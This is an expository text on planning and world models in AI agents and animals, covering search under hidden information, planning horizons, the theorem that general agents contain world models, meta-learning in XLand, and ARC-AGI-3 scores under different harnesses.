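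Obscuro's method is designed for hidden information, but a cruder search can lose to a trained policy that doesn't look ahead. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) tested a search that deals the unseen cards at random before each simulated game. The search won 10% to 26% of its games against an expert program, depending on the number of simulations. It also lost about two thirds of its games against trained policies, although it took one to two seconds per move and they took 0.0003 seconds.

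The random deals lead to a systematic error. Suppose a player can take a sure 0.7 points or try to pick the ace from two face-down cards for 1 point. In each simulated deal, the ace's position is visible to the program, so it values the guess at 1 point. In the real game, the guess is worth only 0.5 points on average. Running more simulations doesn't help, because they all contain the same error. A search given the real cards won 41% to 85% of its games against the expert, so the fair search mainly lacked a way to account for not having that information.

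Language-model agents can write out a plan before they act. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) found that, on each task it examined, planning at some intermediate frequency clearly beat both planning at every step and never planning. Constant replanning uses computation and can make behaviour unstable, since an agent may drop a sound plan before finishing it. The researchers trained agents to replan only when necessary. They also found that agents learned better from examples that included written plans than from the same actions without them, which fits the MuZero finding that planning is valuable during training.

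### Simulated prey in water and on land

Animals face a similar choice between planning and habit when a predator chases them. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated a prey animal crossing a grid of 15 by 15 cells to reach safety. The predator moved one and a half times as fast as the prey on average. It headed for the prey three quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random.

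To simulate open water, the researchers left the grid empty and let the prey see between one and five cells ahead. To simulate land, they added obstacles and let the prey see any distance unless an obstacle was in the way. Obstacles also hid the prey from the predator.

The planning prey ran a tree search before every move. Mugan and MacIver controlled the number of states it simulated (1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000) rather than the number of steps. Simulating 5,000 states covers about six moves if all four directions are open, but the shortest route to safety takes fourteen, so even the prey that simulated the most states could not look ahead all the way to safety.

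The habitual prey chose from paths that the 5,000-state planner had used to escape, and it tended to pick those that had earned the most reward. It then stayed on the chosen path whatever the predator did. This design gives habit and planning the same initial knowledge, so any difference between them comes from the ability to respond.

In open water, simulating more states improved survival most for prey that could see far, because a prey that sees the predator only at the last moment has little to plan with. Seeing further made no detectable difference with 100 simulated states, but it did with 1,000 or 5,000. Yet the habitual prey survived about as often as the best planner at every visual range, because nearly all successful escapes followed the edge of the grid.

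On land, the result depended on clutter, which Mugan and MacIver measured by the entropy of a grid whose cells were either blocked or free. Both survival and the benefit of additional planning were highest at an entropy of 0.4 to 0.6, or roughly 8% to 15% of cells blocked. Planning clearly beat habit in this range, but the two did not differ significantly in emptier or denser grids.

Intermediate clutter favoured planning because it left several good routes, and the best one depended on what the predator did next. The planning prey could hide behind an obstacle, wait, or lure the predator to one side and leave by the other. Nearly empty grids had nowhere to hide, and dense ones had few routes to choose from. The advantage of planning also depended on seeing far enough. When the researchers limited planners' sight to between one and five cells in the grids with the most varied escape routes,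 planners did no better than habitual prey with unlimited sight.

Mugan and MacIver also tested a prey that followed habit in poorly connected areas, such as corridors, and planned when entering or crossing well-connected ones. Its survival did not differ significantly from that of one that always planned. Like the language-model agents, it could save its planning for difficult decisions.

Mugan and MacIver suggest that moving from water to land favoured the evolution of planning, because vertebrates could see about a hundred times as far in air as in water. *A short natural history of mental time travels* takes up this idea and notes that fish have very fast escape reflexes suited to predators that appear suddenly. The simulation makes the idea plausible but can't show that it happened. Mugan and MacIver calculate that habit should work in coral reefs as well as in open water, because reefs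 are so cluttered. Octopuses and their relatives live in water and show some of the best evidence of planning among invertebrates, but they also have unusually sharp vision.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of planning over learned behaviour in general. AlphaGo Zero's network responds to every new position without planning, while the habitual prey could not turn aside when the predator blocked its path. A learned policy that took account of the predator's position might have removed much of planning's advantage. The simulation also favoured planning, because the predator waited while the prey planned, and the prey had a perfect map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves.

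### Game trees in which deeper search does harm

Looking further ahead doesn't always help, even when the rules are perfectly known. Many game programs use minimax search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that for an infinite class of games, deeper minimax search makes the choice of move increasingly random unless the search reaches the end of the game.

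In the simplest of Nau's games, each position offers two moves. Wherever the choice matters, one move keeps a winning position and the other gives it away. Suppose the program's estimate for each position is simply "win" or "loss", and is wrong 10% of the time, independently of its other estimates. Working through the tree gives these probabilities of choosing the right move when the choice matters:

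| Moves searched ahead | Probability of the right move |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 10 | 53% |

Minimax repeatedly takes the highest or lowest of several estimates, so one wrong estimate can change the value of a whole branch. As the search gets deeper, the two moves more often end up with the same value, and the program has to choose between them at random, which would be right 50% of the time.

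Nau reports that this effect doesn't seem to occur in chess or checkers, and the chess program above was still improving at 100,000 searches per move. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) argues that the problem comes from unrealistic assumptions about the errors. In its model, positions have real-valued scores instead of just wins and losses, and treating the errors appropriately is enough to make deeper search helpful again. Nau's theorem therefore shows that deeper search isn't guaranteed to help in general, but it gives little reason to expect harm in ordinary board games.

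### Model errors and the planning horizon

Errors in the world model are a more common problem, because each simulated step starts from the result of the one before. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of predicting each step correctly, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong prediction ruins the plan. The chance that it predicts all ten steps of a ten-step plan correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

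Suppose the agent can either take a sure reward of 1 or follow a plan that gives a reward of 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The plan is worth following only if its probability of success is above one half.

| Accuracy per step | Right after 5 steps | Right after 10 steps | Right after 20 steps | Longest plan worth following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 6 steps |
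| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 68 steps |

An agent that trusts its model completely will follow its plan, however long the plan is. Replanning after every move reduces the damage from errors in the model, since the agent can correct its course when it sees what happened. It can still choose the wrong first move if the model predicts a distant reward that doesn't exist.

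A long horizon also gives the agent more chances to find a plan that only looks good. Suppose the best plan is worth 1.0, the alternatives are worth 0.8, and the model overrates or underrates each plan by 0.3 with equal probability. With one alternative, the agent chooses wrongly 25% of the time, when the model underrates the best plan and overrates the alternative. With ten alternatives, this rises to almost 50%, because the model nearly always overrates at least one of them.

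Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) make this second argument precise in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their agent estimates a model from limited data and plans with a discount factor γ, which can be lower than the factor γ₀ used to judge its performance. When the rewards are fixed and known, the number of policies that could be optimal under some model never falls as γ rises. At γ = 0 there is normally only one, which takes the largest immediate reward in each situation. With ten situations and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal if γ is high enough, so there are many more ways for a chance error in the data to make a bad policy look best.

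Jiang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss from planning this way is at most the sum of two terms. The first, which measures the loss from shortsightedness, is

(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] × R,

where R is the largest possible reward per step. It falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The second term measures the loss from errors in the model. It grows with γ and with the number of policies that could be optimal, and shrinks in proportion to the square root of the amount of data. The best compromise is usually an intermediate horizon that gets longer as the agent collects more data.

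The test used 1,000 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The agents had between 5 and 50 short records of experience, and their performance was judged with a discount factor of 0.99, or a horizon of about 100 steps. On average, the best discount factor for planning was no higher than about 0.65, a horizon of about three steps. It rose with the amount of data in almost all environments.

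The same pattern appeared in a tree search with an accurate model. In RockSample, a standard test problem with hidden information, an intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. With few simulations, the search samples the possible futures only roughly, which has much the same effect as an inaccurate model.

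An agent may be able to find a suitable horizon from its own data. The best fixed γ varied with the amount of data, but when Jiang and colleagues chose γ by cross-validation, comparing candidates on held-back data, it performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each amount.

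## The proof that general agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* proves that an agent must have a world model if it is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. An observer can set such an agent goals and calculate the environment's transition probabilities from its choices alone. The proof applies to any architecture and any training method, so it covers even agents that act from habit, without consulting a world model when they choose an action.

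### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can always see the current state and can reach any state from any other.

The agent receives a goal instead of rewards. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state immediately, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal with alternatives is the depth of its longest alternative.

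The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible robot succeeds 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 has to succeed at least 60% of the time. An agent therefore isn't penalised for goals that no agent could reliably achieve.

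### Bets that reveal a probability

Suppose a taxi driver often crosses a drawbridge and finds it open to traffic on 70% of arrivals. An observer wants to know this figure but can only give the driver goals and watch what the driver does. The observer sets this goal: "Now either signal left and then find the bridge open on at most *k* of your next ten arrivals, or signal right and then find it open on more than *k*." The driver can't influence the bridge, so the only decision is which way to signal.

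| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Better signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect driver signals right when *k* is 6 or less and left when *k* is 7 or more. With ten arrivals, the driver switches at 7 only if the bridge is open between about 65% and 74% of the time, which gives the observer a good estimate.

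The proof works in the same way. The observer watches which of two first actions the agent chooses. In each trial, the agent returns to a particular state, takes a particular action and either does or doesn't land in a particular next state. The observer raises *k* until the agent switches its choice, and repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state. This gives an estimate of the whole transition function, which is the paper's definition of a world model.

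An imperfect agent switches less precisely. If the driver's failure rate is 0.5, the driver may choose the less likely bet as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. The driver can then give either signal at *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, but must give the better one at 5 and 8. The switch can come at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer's estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

### How accurate the recovered model is

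If P is the true probability of a transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each trial uses two sub-goals and the first action uses one, so 25 trials need a depth of 51. With P = 0.5, the number of successes in 25 trials has a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The proof shows that a perfect agent switches within one standard deviation of the mean, so the estimate is wrong by at most 2.5/25 = 0.1. With 100 trials (a depth of 201), the standard deviation is 5 and the maximum error is 0.05.

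| Goal depth | No failures | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The figure of 0.71 is useless, since an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But for any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, so an agent that achieves very deep goals at only a tenth of the best possible rate must still have an accurate model.

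The formula's error bound is looser than necessary for perfect agents. The median number of successes in such a series of trials is always within one of the mean, so a perfect agent's error is at most 0.04 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 201.

Agents can remain ignorant of rare events. A transition with a probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of never happening in 100 trials, so a perfect agent will make the same bets as if the transition were impossible.

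### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At a depth of 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no information. Richens and colleagues prove separately that this limitation is not specific to their method. Even if an agent makes the best possible choice for every goal that must be met in the very next state, its policy does not constrain any transition probability.

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons to light a lamp, and it presses the left one. The left button might work 90% of the time and the right one 10%, or the left 51% and the right 50%. The buttons could also have the same success rate, anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the agent can break ties as it likes. It only has to know that the left button is at least as good as the right. The general proof also relies on ties. Any choice the agent makes is optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects,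 whatever the probabilities of those effects.

So foresight is what makes a world model necessary. In Legg and Hutter's playground slide example, an agent that maximises its next reward only has to know which action gives more reward now, while an agent that plans two steps ahead also has to know where climbing leads.

### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked, and these are the average errors of the recovered probabilities:

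| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of 50, deeper goals hardly reduced the error, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' limited experience and not from the recovery procedure. With 10,000 steps, an agent sees each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If five outcomes are equally likely, estimating their probabilities from 100 observations gives an average error of roughly 0.03, close to the 0.031 in the table.

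However, each agent already had a world model, which it learned from its data and used to plan. The procedure used only the resulting choices. The experiment shows that an observer can recover an existing model, even from an agent that breaks the theorem's assumptions. It doesn't test whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

### Earlier theorems

The best-known precedent is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, which claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which the theorem counts as the model. But a deterministic policy may prescribe the same action in every state. A valve welded open follows such a policy and contains no information about the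 water.

Another group of theorems, associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, shows that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves as if it maximises expected value under some set of beliefs. These beliefs need not match the real environment, and it may even be possible to attribute beliefs and goals to an agent that acts at random. The newer theorem assumes success rather than consistent preferences, so it can recover the environment's true probabilities.

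In a closely related result from 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that performs well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Together, the two results imply that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Adaptability requires a richer world model than competence at many goals, as the drawbridge can illustrate. Suppose a warning light is on whenever the bridge is up. A driver who knows how often this happens can plan a route to any destination without knowing whether the bridge controls the light or the light controls the bridge. If vandals then smash the light, the driver needs to know which controls the other.

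### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes a deterministic agent, and this assumption matters. A driver who tosses a coin to choose the signal picks the better bet half the time. Whatever the value of *k*, the driver succeeds at least half as often as the best possible driver, so the failure rate is at most 0.5. Yet the driver may know nothing about the bridge, and an observer can learn nothing about it from the signals.

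Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that this is the limit for this kind of bet. If a randomising agent's failure rate is below one half, it must favour the better bet whenever the difference is large enough, and an observer who knows the probability of each first action can again find the switch. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. With P = 0.5 and a depth of 201, the maximum error for an agent with no failures is 0.05 if it is deterministic and about 0.07 if it randomises. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.4, the maximum error is 0.06 if it is deterministic and 0.12 if it randomises.

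Cifuentes also removes the assumption that the agent can see the state. The theorem holds even if the agent sees nothing. There is no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the visits that the goal requires. It needs knowledge only for the first action, when it chooses a bet, and it may then achieve the goal without noticing.

This makes the theorem more general but also shows that the goals test little. An agent can pass without being able to navigate, as long as it knows the relevant probabilities. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

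Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. The drawbridge bet combines many possible sequences of open and closed bridges, but each simpler bet compares just two. Suppose a transition has a probability of 0.3. One success is then less likely than three failures in a row (0.3 against 0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). From a perfect agent's two choices, the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32, using goals with a depth of only 9.

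### What a general agent has to remember

In the theorems so far, the agent faces a single environment or is told which one it is in. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must learn from experience which environment it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them when the agent reaches that state.

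For example, two towns might have identical junctions, with the station to the left in one and to the right in the other. To know which way to turn, the driver has to remember something from earlier in the journey. Suppose the driver always reaches the junction, a wrong turn loses a reward worth 0.9 after discounting, and the driver earns 0.09 less than the best possible total in each town. The theorem then implies that someone who could read the driver's memory at the junction could identify the town at least 90% of the time.

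This assumes that the driver could have found out in time. If the towns looked exactly alike until the junction, no driver could be nearly optimal in both. The driver also doesn't have to remember every difference between towns. If two towns have different traffic but the same best route to every destination, the driver can treat them as one.

An agent needs much less than a world model to tell two towns apart. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a condition, that the memory is good enough to estimate the values of extra goals that depend on what happens next. An observer can then approximately reconstruct the local transition probabilities from the memory. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the values of the extra goals are predictions about the next state. The result about separate memories is more informative, since it follows from good performance.

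### Language models and the breadth of their training

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) asks which differences between states of the world a model must represent to make the best possible predictions.

Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states. After a certain question, the next word is either "yes" or "no", and it is "yes" 90% of the time in one state and 10% of the time in the other. If the model's internal encoding separates the two states, its average prediction loss on this word is 0.47 bits. If the encoding merges them, the best the model can do is give each answer a 50% probability, and the loss is 1 bit. The difference of 0.53 bits is the mutual information between the state and the word, as with the plants'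 rain cue.

Dalla Riva proves more generally that the best achievable loss equals the unavoidable minimum exactly when the encoding merges only states that the training text never distinguishes. The pressure to keep a distinction can be very weak, though. If only one training context in a hundred depends on the difference between two states, merging them adds about 0.005 bits to the average loss, and a preference for simple encodings may remove the distinction.

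Adding training tasks can force the model to separate more states, but never allows it to merge states that it previously had to separate. Broad training therefore requires a more detailed representation of the world than narrow training. In earlier research on perception that Dalla Riva cites, selection for a single task generally favoured encodings that don't track the world, and simulated selection for many tasks reversed this result.

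The argument fails if a separate copy of the model is fine-tuned for each task, because each copy's encoding only has to preserve the differences that matter for its own task. Even a clever prompt can't restore a distinction that the trained model doesn't make in any context.

These results describe the best possible model, and they don't show that training will find it or that a real model is large enough to match it. They also concern a weaker kind of world model than the one Richens and colleagues study, because an encoding can separate two states of the world without predicting how an action would change either.

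### What a specialist can do without

These theorems show what broad competence requires, not that a broadly competent agent does better than a specialist. Suppose a driver only ever faces the drawbridge bet with *k* = 5. This driver only needs to know whether the bridge is open more than about 55% of the time. If it is, always signalling right does as well as any strategy could. A driver who has to bet correctly for every *k* needs a much more precise estimate of how often the bridge is open, but can at best tie with the specialist at *k* = 5.

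The theorem even provides an argument for specialising. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise to a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. A specialist can ignore whatever doesn't affect its one goal. A world model also uses resources, as a bacterium's sensor does, and the theorem doesn't account for them.

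The argument for generality is that a single model can serve many purposes. The proof needs only a small set of simple either-or goals, but the model they reveal contains enough information to plan for any goal in the environment. Training on simple tasks could therefore give an agent the knowledge it needs for tasks it was never trained on. Richens and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the unexpected abilities of large AI models. But the agent would still have to find good plans, and small errors in the model could ruin long plans.

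Richens and colleagues also say that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. In reinforcement learning, a model-free method trains a policy without building an explicit world model. Part of its appeal is that it seems to avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. Developers can still train agents this way, but the theorem shows that an agent that becomes general enough will have a world model in its policy, so the method doesn't avoid that difficulty. The theorem doesn't establish whether such an agent would learn faster or perform better with an explicit model, and the benefits of planning in the last section varied greatly from task to task.

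### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Whether this counts as having a world model depends partly on the definition. Zhu observes that people use the term for many things, including learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model.

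Suppose an agent stores its bets in a table and acts only by looking up the matching row, so no part of it predicts what will happen next. The test environment has 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 trials and *k* ranging from 0 to 99, the table needs 200,000 rows, each giving the right first action for one bet. An observer could still recover every transition probability to within about 0.01 from those actions.

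Such a table is very wasteful, since a list of 2,000 probabilities is enough to fill it in. An agent with limited memory is therefore more likely to store something like the probabilities and calculate its choices from them. This seems plausible for large neural networks that handle a huge range of goals, but it relies on an assumption about efficient storage that isn't part of the theorem.

To find out whether a network uses its model, researchers have to look inside it. In some studies of networks that play board games, researchers identified internal activity that represents the position on the board. They then altered this activity and checked whether the network chose its moves as if the position had changed. This is better evidence of use than the policy alone can provide. Richens and colleagues point out that researchers often have to decide in advance what to look for, and that it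 can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the tool used to detect it. They add that these methods usually recover the current state but not the rules by which it changes.

An observer who infers the agent's model from its policy may also underestimate what the agent knows, because an agent with an accurate model can still choose badly if it plans badly. If the agent plans well with a mistaken model, the same procedure recovers the mistaken model, and the observer would need independent knowledge of the environment to tell that it was wrong.

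## Learning unfamiliar tasks during the test: XLand and ARC-AGI-3

The player who kept count in the coin-guessing game always guessed whichever side had come up most often. This rule stayed the same and only the count changed, which was enough to adapt to weighted coins. A neural network can adapt in the same way. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed during the test, and it keeps what it learns about the new task in its memory of recent observations, actions and rewards. Researchers call this learning from context. Someone had to think of the counting rule, but training on many different tasks can produce such rules automatically.

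### Why training on many tasks produces a learner

An agent that trains in one maze learns the way out of that maze. If it gets a different maze every time, a memorised route is useless, and training favours a good way of exploring mazes instead. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this method, known as meta-learning, works. Their simplest example is a network that predicts coin tosses:

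1. The training program picks a coin at random, without revealing its bias, and clears the network's memory.
2. The network gives a probability for each toss before seeing the result. It can store information from one toss to the next.
3. After many coins, the program adjusts the weights so that the network gives higher probabilities to the results that actually occurred.

Suppose the coins' chances of landing heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of all sequences then start with a head, and a third start with two heads, so the chance of a second head after a first is (1/3)/(1/2), or two thirds. The network must predict exactly this chance to get the best possible score. More generally, after *n* heads in *t* tosses, the best prediction for the chance of heads on the next toss is (*n* + 1)/(*t* + 2).

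Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the same formula. The rule doesn't have to be built into the network, because the training data already reflect it. Coins that favour heads produce most of the sequences that start with heads, so among training sequences with the same history, the possible coins occur in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. The most accurate prediction of the next toss averages over the coins in those proportions. The same argument applies to any collection of training tasks.

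Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses and plotted its memory states. In theory, only the numbers of heads and tails matter, so "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" should lead to the same state. The plot closely resembled the theoretical diagram.

The theory assumes that training finds the best possible predictor and that the network has enough memory to store it. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) also suggests that training moves agents towards this ideal, and that they reach it where possible.

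But the predictions are ideal only for the kinds of tasks used in training. If ten tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails, the coin formula still gives 6/12, or 50%, for the next toss. A person would see the pattern, but the formula ignores it because each toss of the training coins was independent of the previous ones. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner needs assumptions, and here the training tasks provide them. The network has to train on a huge amount of data from these tasks before it can learn a new one from a few examples.

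Meta-learning can happen even when nobody has set separate tasks. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network with limited memory, reading one long stream of data, must keep returning to the same memory states, and each return acts like the start of a new task. This could partly explain why language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, although real training is messier than the idealised case.

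### A few pulls of a two-armed bandit

A two-armed bandit is a pair of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. If each pull pays 1 or nothing, and the machines' chances in training are spread evenly, like those of the coins, the estimated chance for each machine is (wins + 1)/(pulls + 2).

| Pull | Machine | Result | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
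| 1 | A | Win | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A | Loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A | Loss | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | Win | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The agent switches to B after the third pull because its record of the game has changed. Its weights are the same as before the first pull.

However, an agent can sometimes earn more by choosing the option with the lower estimate. Suppose A has paid out on five of nine pulls, which gives an estimate of 6/11, or 0.545, and B is untried at 0.5. With one pull left, the agent should choose A. With two left, choosing A twice earns 1.09 on average. If the agent tries B first, it can stay with B at 0.67 if B pays out, or return to A at 0.545 if it doesn't. This earns an average of 0.5 + (0.67 + 0.545)/2 = 1.11. Training that rewards the total over all the pulls therefore favours some exploration without anyone programming it in, whereas training that rewards only the next pull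 would give the agent no reason to try B.

Ortega and colleagues describe another version, in which the agent learns to imitate an expert who knows which machine is better. The agent can't see what the expert knows, so it learns to choose each machine with the probability that it is the better one. After the third pull in the table, it would choose B 60% of the time.

### DeepMind's XLand agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, applies meta-learning on a much larger scale. The agent, AdA, moves through small three-dimensional worlds and sees only what is in front of it. Each task combines a world, a goal and rules about objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The game can hide some or all of the rules, so the agent has to experiment.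 This collection, called XLand, has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

A trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, then the world resets, but the agent keeps its memory. During training, AdA had between one and six trials at a task before the program cleared its memory and gave it a new task.

The main single-player agent had a pool of 25 billion tasks. Most tasks picked at random would have been too easy or too hard to teach it anything, so the program kept an archive of the tasks it estimated would teach the agent most. A smaller agent acted as a teacher at the start. Training took 100 billion steps, more than a century of play at normal speed.

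DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks of the same general kind. More trials raised its score on over 80% of the tasks. The second trial helped most, but scores were still rising at 13 trials, more than twice as many as AdA had in training. In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end. AdA tried different combinations, found the right one, and carried out the solution faster in later trials.

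DeepMind fine-tuned a copy of AdA to specialise in the test tasks and counted that copy's reward as a full score. In the task with the dead end, the original AdA came close to a full score after eight trials, without any change to its weights. Learning to adapt didn't lower AdA's score on the first trial, where it matched an agent that had trained only on single trials.

Human players and AdA both improved with practice on 30 tasks that DeepMind had designed by hand. AdA improved at least as steeply, especially in the early trials. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so rates of improvement are a better comparison than scores. AdA solved a few tasks that people couldn't, probably because people found the controls difficult. AdA failed a task that people solved, which required using one object as a tool to move another. The Bayesian account would predict this failure,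 because such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The phrase "human timescale" applies only to learning during the test, since AdA started with a century of experience in XLand that the players didn't have.

To measure the value of variety, DeepMind trained agents on a pool of 200 million tasks instead of 25 billion. These agents scored lower on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on the larger pool, most clearly at the lower end of the range of scores. Scores fell more for the larger of the two networks, which suggests that large networks are more likely to overfit, meaning they learn details of their training tasks that don't carry over to new ones. Even 200 million tasks were too few to get the full benefit of a large network.

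Adaptation also depended on memory. In XLand, networks that could look back at stored moments adapted, but a plain recurrent network, which has to compress its whole past into one running summary, couldn't. A longer memory helped most when the agent had many trials.

### Games without instructions

XLand's test tasks were new to AdA, but most came from the same generator as its training tasks. The ARC benchmarks are meant to test systems on tasks their developers haven't prepared them for. In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same type, which take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds.

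*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaces the puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize has made 25 of the games public and keeps the other 110 private.

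The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with a person playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)². Only actions in the game count, so thinking for longer does not lower the score. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, a system that completes three might score as follows (the action counts are invented).

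| Level | Weight | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0% |

The total is 15%. A system that completed every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%. ARC Prize stops a system at five times the baseline, when the level is worth 4%. A system that needs fewer actions than the baseline gets a bonus on that level, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

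The human baseline for each level is roughly the middle performance among the people who completed it. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games because each game qualified only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

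The choice of baseline affects the scores too. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that the baseline was the second-best of ten players and that the top score was 0.37%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. After ARC Prize revised the method in April, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, so the best general-purpose models scored close to zero under both methods.

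That changed within six months. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, beating the previous record of 7.8% set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two new records for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### Where the adaptation happens

The two Astra scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at several levels of reasoning effort.

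| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

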